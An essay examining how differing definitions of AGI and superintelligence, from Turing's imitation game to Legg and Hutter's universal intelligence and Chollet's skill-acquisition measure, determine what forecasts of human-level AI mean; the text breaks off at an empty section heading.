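# Is human-level AI a well-posed target? Definitions of AGI and superintelligence, and how they decide what "how far are we" means

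## What a definition of human-level AI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human breadth and level of ability. Narrow AI handles one kind of task, such as chess or speech recognition. Superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds human ability, and most definitions require it to do so across nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI differ on what "roughly" means, and none is generally accepted. Yet companies, governments and investors make plans based on when they expect AI to reach human level.

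Two careful people can give very different dates for human-level AI and both be right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, describes a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. The researcher is predicting when the first AGI system will exist, probably inside the company that built it, while the economist is predicting when AGI will affect jobs and productivity. Between those two dates, firms have to build the system into their products and routines, which can take a long time. American manufacturing began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag may be shorter for AI.

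Definitions explain only part of the disagreement over dates. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. But the part that comes from definitions is easier to fix, because that requires no new knowledge about AI. Differing definitions also have practical effects. In wargames held in 2024, players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

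### Human-level is not human-like

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably. *Human-like* intelligence works by processes comparable to ours, while *human-level* intelligence gets comparable results. A system can have either one without the other. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies better than any person but does it nothing like a person.

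A definition of human-level AI has to settle whether the term includes human limits. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes testing a new AI by asking it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number. It can do neither, and its makers explain that they have built a *human-level* AI and that most people can't do those things either. Hardly anyone who asks about human-level AI wants it to have those limits. Computers also already vastly exceed people at arithmetic, so a machine that equalled people elsewhere would not naturally count as "human-level". *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) therefore uses the term "Human-Capable" for an AI that is at least as intelligent as people in each significant dimension of human intelligence, with no upper limit on any of them.

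Subasioglu and Subasioglu want a definition based on process. Their best argument is that a test score mixes capacity with exposure. A system may fail because it lacks the ability or because it was never exposed to the material, and it may pass because the answers were in its training data. That is a good reason to distrust any single score, but a weaker reason to stop using level of performance in the definition. Someone who wants to know when machines could do people's work would accept a mechanism completely unlike a human's if it did the work.

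### A vague term and an unfinished question

"Human level" is vague, but vagueness is the smaller of its problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. "Tall" is vague because some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring them doesn't settle the matter. "Tall" also needs a comparison group, because the same man can be tall in one population and not in another. Naming the group solves that second problem, but the borderline cases remain.

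Leaving out the group is *underspecification*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a man with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who says that he is going to visit one of them. His sentence is clear, but even with a better map, nobody can say how long the journey will take until he names a city. Once he says "Toronto", a little vagueness remains because it is unclear exactly where a city begins, but this changes the journey time by only a few minutes.

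"When will AI reach human level?" is largely an underspecified comparison. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) lists what is missing: a canonical set of tasks, an agreed way to combine abilities into one measure, and a fixed budget of resources. Humans also differ widely in education, culture and access to tools. The paper concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. The list is right, but the conclusion matters less to a forecaster than to a theorist, because a forecaster can use a sociological comparison, such as "tall for an eighteenth-century French man".

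*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows that whether the same systems count as AGI can depend on the definition. It tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could pass under definitions based on task performance. It fails under definitions based on depth and breadth of ability, on human psychological testing, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions the answer remains open, for lack of evidence that the systems could replace workers. A sixth position rejects the yes-or-no question. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems might get different verdicts, and one person did all the scoring.

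Some philosophers would say that defining "human level" more precisely will not end the argument over what it means. Aguilera Briones draws on W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, a term that both describes and expresses approval, so that competent speakers keep disagreeing about it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) likewise treats the choices behind influential accounts of AGI as value-laden and contingent, and warns against mistaking them for technical questions. If that is correct, there is no single correct definition of "human level" to discover, but a forecaster can still choose one and state it.

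### The five choices

Aguilera Briones finds at least three hidden parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Anyone applying the phrase also has to settle how to combine the results and who decides.

The *reference human* is the person or group with whom a machine is compared. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. His "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare machines with a single well-educated individual, not with the combined knowledge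 of all such individuals. The distinction matters because no one is at once a leading surgeon, tax lawyer and translator of Korean, so a machine that equalled the best specialist in every field would surpass everyone who has ever lived. Some forecasters nevertheless use roughly that standard. Sarma and colleagues describe "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

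A definition also has to settle which tasks count. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and actuators. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that requires a body, in which a machine enters an ordinary American home and works out how to make coffee. Generality can also be a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a Google DeepMind scheme, in which a system is either narrow or general, with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's proposal for five levels of generality, the highest of which covers every human cognitive task. A machine that can do each task in a job separately may still not be able to do the job. A nurse, for example, calculates doses, lifts patients, notices that something is wrong and calms a frightened family, all in one shift. In survey figures that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers'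 median date for full automation of labor is 69 years later than their median date for machines that beat people at every task.

The *aggregation rule* turns many results into one verdict. Suppose a machine takes ten tests on which the reference human scores 100, and it scores 200 on eight of them and 40 on the other two. It reaches human level if the rule uses the average score, which is 168, or requires beating the human on most tests. It fails if the rule requires matching the human on every test. If it had scored 120 on all ten, it would have passed under all three rules. The choice of rule therefore matters most when a system is far above people on some tasks and below them on others, a profile researchers often call "jagged".

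Then there are the conditions, which people tend to leave out altogether:

- Cost and speed. One sample question in Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* allows the machine to cost almost 10,000 times as much as the employee. A machine at that price could reach human level and replace nobody.
- Tools. A doctor with reference books is a harder opponent than a doctor without them, and a model with a search engine is a different candidate from the same model alone.
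- Learning on the job. A new employee may be useless in the first week and excellent after six months. Does the machine have to improve like that, or only perform on the day?
- Feasibility and adoption. A machine that *could* do the work is one thing, and a machine that employers *use* for it is another. This is where the researcher and the economist part ways. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their measure does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion.

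Finally, a definition has to settle who judges whether a system meets it. For any definition meant as a public standard, Aguilera Briones proposes recording who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise the rule. A company that chooses the tests and marks them may still report the truth, but other people have less reason to believe it. No institution has general authority to certify AGI, so it is unclear who could rule on a claim like the one made in September 2026 that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

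### When the question is well posed

In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a mathematical problem to be well posed: a solution exists, it is unique, and it changes continuously with the problem's inputs, without sudden jumps. Finding the highest point of a mountain range can fail the third condition. If two summits are less than a metre apart in height, a metre of snow on the lower one moves the highest point to a different mountain.

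Each condition for a well-posed equation has a fair counterpart for definitions. For existence, the counterpart is that someone can decide whether a given system meets the definition. The decision analyst Ronald Howard suggested imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but has no judgment. She could say whether an AI will beat the median score of a thousand named adults on a named exam before 2030, but to say whether AI will reach human level by then, she would have to ask what you mean. A definition also fails this condition if its parts conflict. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) requires a useful definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and its example of inconsistency is a definition presented as general that covers only a subset of tasks.

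The counterpart of uniqueness is *agreement*, which means that competent judges with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. Parallel Forecast gives the example of a speech-recognition question that resolves "yes" if a reputable journal article finds that commercial software is better than people. Suppose an article finds the software better in some domains but worse in most. One judge could then answer yes and another no without either misreading the text.

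That kind of disagreement makes it impossible to score forecasts properly. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest that used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave AGI a 90 percent chance by some date scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the judge says that it arrived and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if the judge says that it did not, so without an agreed judgment the same forecast could be excellent or terrible. A loose definition of AGI also makes it very easy to defend a failed forecast in two ways the paper describes, by claiming that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually.

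Hadamard's continuity becomes *stability*, which means that small changes in wording should not move the date much. Parallel Forecast compares asking when machines could do 100 percent of jobs with asking when they could do 99.999 percent. The two dates may be far apart, because an odd job such as underwater basket weaving could be surprisingly hard to automate for reasons that interest no one. Let *t* be the year in which machines first match the reference human at a given job, and assume that they never fall back. The arrival date is the largest *t* if the definition requires every job, and the median *t* if it requires half of them. One unusually hard job can therefore push the maximum back fifty years while barely changing the median.

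A definition that uses "every" therefore gives a fragile date. Using "most" gives a steadier one, but only after someone specifies whether it means 51 percent or 90. Until then, people can disagree about whether the definition has been met. A large change in the date is reasonable when the definition moves from tasks to occupations, because the forecast is then about something different. It is a problem when the date moves by decades after an edit that the author thought trivial.

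A question can pass on all three counts and still be a bad question. Parallel Forecast gives the example of a question about whether an incident would cause loss of life in the South China Sea by 2018. A battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have made the answer "yes" without telling anyone about the risk of war. How much precision a definition needs also depends on its use. False alarms are acceptable in a definition meant to trigger early protective action, as Aguilera Briones notes, but not in one used to decide, for a regulator or under a contract, whether AGI has arrived.

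## Turing's test and the early predictions, 1950 to 2007

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game whose results people could count. He thought it absurd to answer the original question by studying how people use the words "machine" and "think", because that would amount to an opinion poll.

In Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes over the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often with the machine as with the man. Later in the paper, a man plays the woman's part. In most modern versions, the interrogator has to say which player is human.

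Because the answers are typed, looks, voice and strength don't matter, but the interrogator can raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. The machine is allowed to deceive. In his example, it takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and then answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Consistently perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine, so Turing expected a machine programmed for the game to make mistakes on purpose.

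Turing admitted that the game might be unfair to machines. A machine could do something that deserves to be called thinking and still be bad at passing for a man, just as a man would be bad at passing for a machine. Turing called this objection very strong, and answered only that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play well. So in his scheme, failing the game is weak evidence that a machine can't think, though passing counts for a lot.

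### One author, two dates

Turing's forecast for the year 2000 was less demanding than his criterion. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The machine would therefore have to fool interrogators at least 30 percent of the time, compared with half the time if they were just guessing. He expected these computers to have a memory of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes), some 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer of the time.

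*Who are you?* (2026) notes that the five minutes and the 70 percent are part of Turing's forecast, not his criterion. People still confuse the two. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot had passed the Turing test because it fooled a third of the judges. The chatbot posed as Eugene Goostman, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its bad English and gaps in its knowledge.

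Turing gave a much later date for the unrestricted game. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, according to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Within two years, he had given 2000 for a five-minute chat and 2052 or later for a full interrogation. He may have become more pessimistic in between, but the change in conditions could explain the whole gap.

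Turing's forecast for 2000 was fairly easy to check, and it failed. The programs entered that year for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest modelled on the imitation game, came nowhere near meeting the forecast. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Checking that would require an opinion poll, which he had rejected on the paper's first page as a way to decide whether machines can think.

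### Any work that a man can do

The founders of AI research predicted what machines would be able to do, mostly without referring to Turing's game. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down many of these predictions in their original sources. He thinks AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers have often exaggerated it.

In a 1957 talk Herbert Simon said that "in a visible future" the problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Nothing could refute this, because he never said how far ahead a future stops being visible. In the same talk he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Chess has an official champion, so by the end of 1967 everyone could see that he was wrong. (IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in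 1997.)

In his 1960 essay *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?*, Simon made his best-known prediction, that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage gives people a lasting comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. But comparative advantage concerns who should do a job, not who can. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still does better to leave him the typing. Simon could consistently believe that machines would be able to do every job by 1980 and that people would still do many of them. On that reading, he was forecasting feasibility under the strictest possible aggregation rule, which requires machines to be capable of every job. Any one of the thousands of jobs that no machine could do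 in 1980 is therefore enough to refute him.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, made predictions that were harder to check. In 1961 he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." The word "may" makes that compatible with any outcome. In his 1967 textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". A generation puts the deadline roughly in the 1990s. A strict judge would also need a list of compartments and a number that counts as few, but machines were still so far from most human abilities by then that hardly anyone would have needed the list to see that the prediction had failed.

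The most extreme quotation of the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected, in three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. This is a rather good definition because it names a reference human and five tasks, at least two of which need a body. But Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and years later still maintained that Darrach had made it up. Darrach also called Turing "Ronald" and described the robot Shakey, which could barely manage a straight corridor, as almost ready to explore the Moon. The article is therefore poor evidence of what AI researchers expected in 1970.

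### The 1972 poll

A poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, which Michie (1973) reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, is better evidence. They estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent answered twenty years or less, 32 percent between twenty and fifty years, and 42 percent more than fifty. Most were far more cautious than Simon. Nobody seems to have asked how confident they were, a question that surveys from 2012 on usually include. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, Michie says little about the method and may not have run the poll himself.

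Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet turned out to be wrong. That count is now out of date, because the fifty years ended in 2022. "Adult human level" does not specify which adult or which tasks, but most definitions would not count any system that existed in 2022. By those definitions, the 42 percent who answered "more than fifty years" were right.

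Michie offered a target that was easier to check. He listed seven abilities that a working model of an "Integrated Cognitive System" should have, including making plans, recovering when a plan fails, accepting new goals and learning general lessons from past successes and failures. The software that guided Apollo to the Moon and back scored well on only one of the seven, because its programmers had prepared routines for everything likely to happen. Michie thought a trip to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine, because the stairs may be blocked or the front door locked, and nobody can write a routine for every such case. In 1973 each of the seven abilities already existed in some experimental system, and he thought primitive models with all of them were not very far off. He treated the step from there to near-human performance as a separate question.

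### Always twenty years away?

Human-level AI has a reputation for always being about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, checked this against a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year assigned a 50 percent chance if there was one, and the median if the entry summarised many experts. If a 
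predictor dated only partial AI or only superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34 percent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering weak evidence that experts prefer dates in that range, and concluded that expertise made no visible difference. They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

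The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) found that the column used for the comparison recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. The 62 predictions counted as expert were those labelled "expert authority", and some people appeared on both sides, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, the statistician whose 1965 paper described an "ultraintelligent machine". Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. Armstrong then recounted by profession, using a wider window of 10 to 25 years. Overall, 36 percent of predictions fell within that window, including 54 percent of those by researchers working on AGI, 47 percent by futurists, 27 percent by other AI researchers and 13 percent by everyone else. People do tend to predict AI in a couple of decades,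 but the tendency is strongest among those who had chosen to work on general AI or to write about the future.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removes duplicates and survey summaries from the same data, leaving 65 predictions. All six made before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the median of 30 years. By chance that would happen about once in 64 times (½⁶), so the pioneers seem to have been unusually optimistic. But the sample is skewed. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the predictions came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who made public statements also gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, perhaps because someone who expects nothing for a century has less reason to announce it.

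Armstrong's coding makes the dates look more comparable than they are. AI Impacts notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be coded as dates fifty years apart, although the speakers probably mean much the same. Armstrong and Sotala took fifty-year gaps between experts' predictions as strong evidence that experts predict badly. Some of that spread probably comes from grouping predictions of partial AI, human-level AI and superintelligence together.

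### From "AI" to "AGI"

By the early 1980s, the excitement in AI was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. The collection Muehlhauser studied contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. People who still wanted a general machine needed a name for it other than "AI".

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. An army or a factory could test the last criterion by putting the system to work. Complexity and speed are harder to test because there is no agreed unit for comparing a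 brain with a computer.

Gubrud's term did not catch on. A few years later, Shane Legg independently suggested the same phrase to his former employer, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was looking for a title for a book about general AI. (Legg went on to co-found DeepMind and, with Marcus Hutter, devised a formal measure of intelligence.) The book, which Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2007. They loosely described AGI as systems that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, learn to solve new ones, and have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control. This description did not compare the systems with humans. In 2007 "AGI" was mainly the name of a research aim, and a prediction of "AGI by 2030" without further criteria could not clearly have been proved wrong.

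Two tests from the same years are much more concrete. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, who helped build the robot Shakey, proposed the *employment test*, which measures progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Settling a prediction with this test requires a list of jobs, a standard of acceptable work and the fraction that counts as human level. Nilsson also wanted a single system that could learn any of thousands of jobs, but thousands of separate programs could reach the same score.

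Steve Wozniak's *coffee test* dates from a 2007 interview in which he doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Like Michie's trip to the tobacconist, this is a chore that people find trivial because they have practised moving around and handling things all their lives. A single success would prove Wozniak wrong, but a test of human-level AI needs more detail, such as how many houses the robot must manage and how long it may take. A robot that can do nothing but make coffee could also pass.

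### Machines pass

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-player game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Some models received only basic instructions for the game, while others also received a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang.

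*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the published version of the study, which adds a replication with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations. The table gives the results of the original study and the replication, including the share of correct identifications to compare with Turing's 70 percent.

| System | Persona | Minutes | Interrogator chose the machine as human | Interrogator was right |
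|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 5 | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 5 | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 5 | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 5 | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA (1960s chatbot) | no | 5 | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | no | 5 | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 15 | 59% | 41% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 15 | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA | no | 15 | 17% | 83% |

Even without a persona, both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met the threshold in Turing's forecast, about 25 years after the date he gave. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, fell only seven percentage points short, so the threshold was low. With a persona, the models also met Jones and Bergen's stricter standard, that interrogators do no better than chance. That is still not quite Turing's criterion, because Jones and Bergen did not measure how often a man fools interrogators by posing as a woman.

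Other experiments, with weaker designs, had similar results. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. When the partner was a bot, players recognised it only 60 percent of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish version in which the final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The model met the criterion the researchers had registered in advance, but with only 36 games, the experiment could have missed a sizeable advantage for the interrogators. The difference between the right and wrong shares was 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −30 to +36.

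### Did anyone move the goalposts?

AI researchers often accuse critics of moving the goalposts, which means replacing a standard with a harder one as soon as a machine meets it. Chess is the usual example. Some of the first AI scientists believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. After computers won at chess, many people decided that chess had never needed much general intelligence.

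People who ask for longer games and harder questions in the Turing test are going back to an old standard. Turing discussed a stricter version of the test on the radio in 1952, and expected machines to need at least 100 years to stand a chance at it. When a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, reported the 2025 result, one reader wanted stricter conditions before anyone called it a pass.

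Showing that a critic moved the goalposts requires evidence that they accepted the test before machines could pass it and rejected it afterwards. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing answered in 1950, is a poor example. In 1949 Jefferson had demanded that a machine write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, which no typed conversation can establish. Turing only guessed that Jefferson would accept the game if the machine's answers were good enough.

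The dates also count against the charge. Simon referred to "any work" in 1960, Gubrud to industrial and military operations in 1997, Nilsson to jobs in 2005 and Wozniak to making coffee in 2007. All four chose something harder than five minutes of chat years before a machine could pass Turing's test, so they cannot have been reacting to a machine passing it.

The experiment suggests that the short test is a poor measure of ability, which is a better reason for losing interest in it. GPT-4o could write software and translate between dozens of languages, yet it scored slightly below ELIZA, which could do neither. Giving GPT-4.5 the persona doubled its score without adding to its knowledge of mathematics or law. According to Dolan, interrogators mostly made small talk and tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real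 Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

A defender of Turing can blame the five-minute format. An expert interrogator with a week could ask for a legal brief or a working program, and a machine that passed would have shown a great deal. I think this defence is right as far as it goes, but even the longer test is an odd way to find out what machines can do, because a machine has to hide any ability that would give it away. One that drafts the brief in ten seconds has to wait a day before sending it.

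## Definitions based on learning: universal intelligence and ARC-AGI

Nilsson's employment test and Wozniak's coffee test check what a machine can already do, so a builder who knows the tasks in advance can prepare the machine for each one. Other definitions measure how well a system handles tasks it has not seen before. One is a formula from 2007 that covers every environment a computer could simulate and does not refer to people. Another underlies ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that compare machines with members of the public. In 2026, the same model matched people on the latest ARC-AGI test with some surrounding software and fell well short of them with other software.

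### Every environment a computer could simulate

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reduced a large collection of informal definitions to one idea: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then gave each part of that phrase a mathematical form. An agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program, takes actions. An environment answers each action with an observation and a reward. The agent's *universal intelligence* is

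Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, such as a maze or a game of chess.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
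- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the *reference machine*.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The formula needs weights because there are infinitely many environments, and infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

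Suppose only two environments exist. In one, the agent earns reward by pressing two buttons alternately, and a 3-bit program describes the environment. The other is chess, which takes 10 bits. (Real programs would be far longer.) The weights are 1/8 for the buttons and 1/1,024 for chess. A chess computer that wins every game but never works out the buttons scores 0 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A simple learner that gets 80 percent of the reward from the buttons and loses every game of chess scores 0.8 × 1/8 + 0 × 1/1,024 = 0.1, about a hundred times as much.

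Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Kasparov, also ranks low on Legg and Hutter's measure, below a program that just keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a strong player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

### A precise scale with no human mark on it

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which nobody can check completely either, though statisticians routinely test for randomness. A tester could similarly estimate the score by generating a sample of environments, running the agent in each and weighting the results. A theoretical agent called AIXI would get the highest possible score. It considers every environment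 that could have produced its experience so far and picks the action with the best expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it isn't computable either.

The choice of reference machine causes more trouble. A program that is short in one computer language may be long in another, and translating between them adds at most a fixed number of bits. Mathematicians usually ignore such constants, but here the constant is in an exponent, so 20 extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a million. In the example above, if the reference machine had chess built in, describing chess might take 3 bits and describing the buttons 10. The chess computer would then score 0.125 and the learner 0.0008, which reverses their order.

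Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such reversals have almost no limit. For any policy that a computer can carry out, including one that does nothing, some choice of reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as you like. Another choice gives AIXI a score close to zero. To show this, they construct an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent takes AIXI's first action, and full reward forever if it takes any other. They then choose a reference machine that puts nearly all the weight on this environment. They called the measure, which Hutter had helped devise, "entirely subjective".

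These machines are obviously contrived. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. That defence needs an agreed account of which machines are simple or natural, and Leike and Hutter report that attempts to find one have failed. Requiring a machine to be easy to translate into some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because the standard machine still has to be chosen.

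The preference for simplicity is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. One practical reason to doubt the preference is that describing a hospital or a law firm takes an enormous program, so competence there adds almost nothing to the score. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* objects that no system with finite resources could perform strongly in every computable environment. That is a good reason not to aim for the maximum score, but the measure can still score systems that are not good at everything.

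The formula doesn't specify a human level, which is the main difficulty for anyone forecasting human-level AI. Legg and Hutter did this deliberately because they wanted an absolute scale, whereas an IQ score only ranks a person within a group. They did not know where people would fall on their scale. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, so they thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Until someone measures people on a fixed reference machine, "human-level universal intelligence" has no threshold, so no one can estimate when AI will reach it.

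### Skill that money can buy

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) keeps the mathematics of shortest programs but defines intelligence with reference to people. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that skill at any given task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because its builders can produce as much skill as they want with training data or built-in knowledge. Skill at chess is evidence of general ability in a person, who must have been good at learning to acquire it, but not in a program, which may have learned nothing. This distinction gives people who stopped being impressed by chess programs a better defence against the charge of moving the goalposts.

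Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills across some set of tasks. Leaving out the technical detail, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

*Priors* are the part of the solution that the system has at the start, and *experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the simplest program that handles the practice cases also handles the test, so a system gets no credit for a task that needs no adaptation. Suppose two learners with priors of 0.1 both reach a skill of 1 on a task with difficulty 0.5. An exam that measured only final skill would give them the same mark. Under this definition, the learner that needs 0.4 of experience scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1, while the one that needs 0.9 scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5.

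The full score is an average over tasks, each weighted by how much someone values it. Chollet calls these values subjective and does not offer his definition as the only correct one. To measure human-like intelligence, he would choose tasks that matter to people and rely only on knowledge people seem to be born with: that objects persist, that some things act on goals, and the basics of small numbers and geometry. Like universal intelligence, the exact score cannot be computed.

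*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether skill-acquisition efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that it is one manifestation. The difference between having a skill and learning it efficiently matters for forecasts about work, because a surgeon who has stopped learning new techniques is still very useful to her patients, and so would be a machine that learned surgery inefficiently from a million recordings.

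Chollet's formula measures efficiency only in terms of information. He noted that a definition could also count computation, time, energy and risk, but left them out.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The word "any" makes this definition strict, because a single skill the system could not acquire would disqualify it. The definition does not specify which human the system is compared with or which resource it must use efficiently, so the foundation's tests have to supply those details.

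### Three versions in seven years

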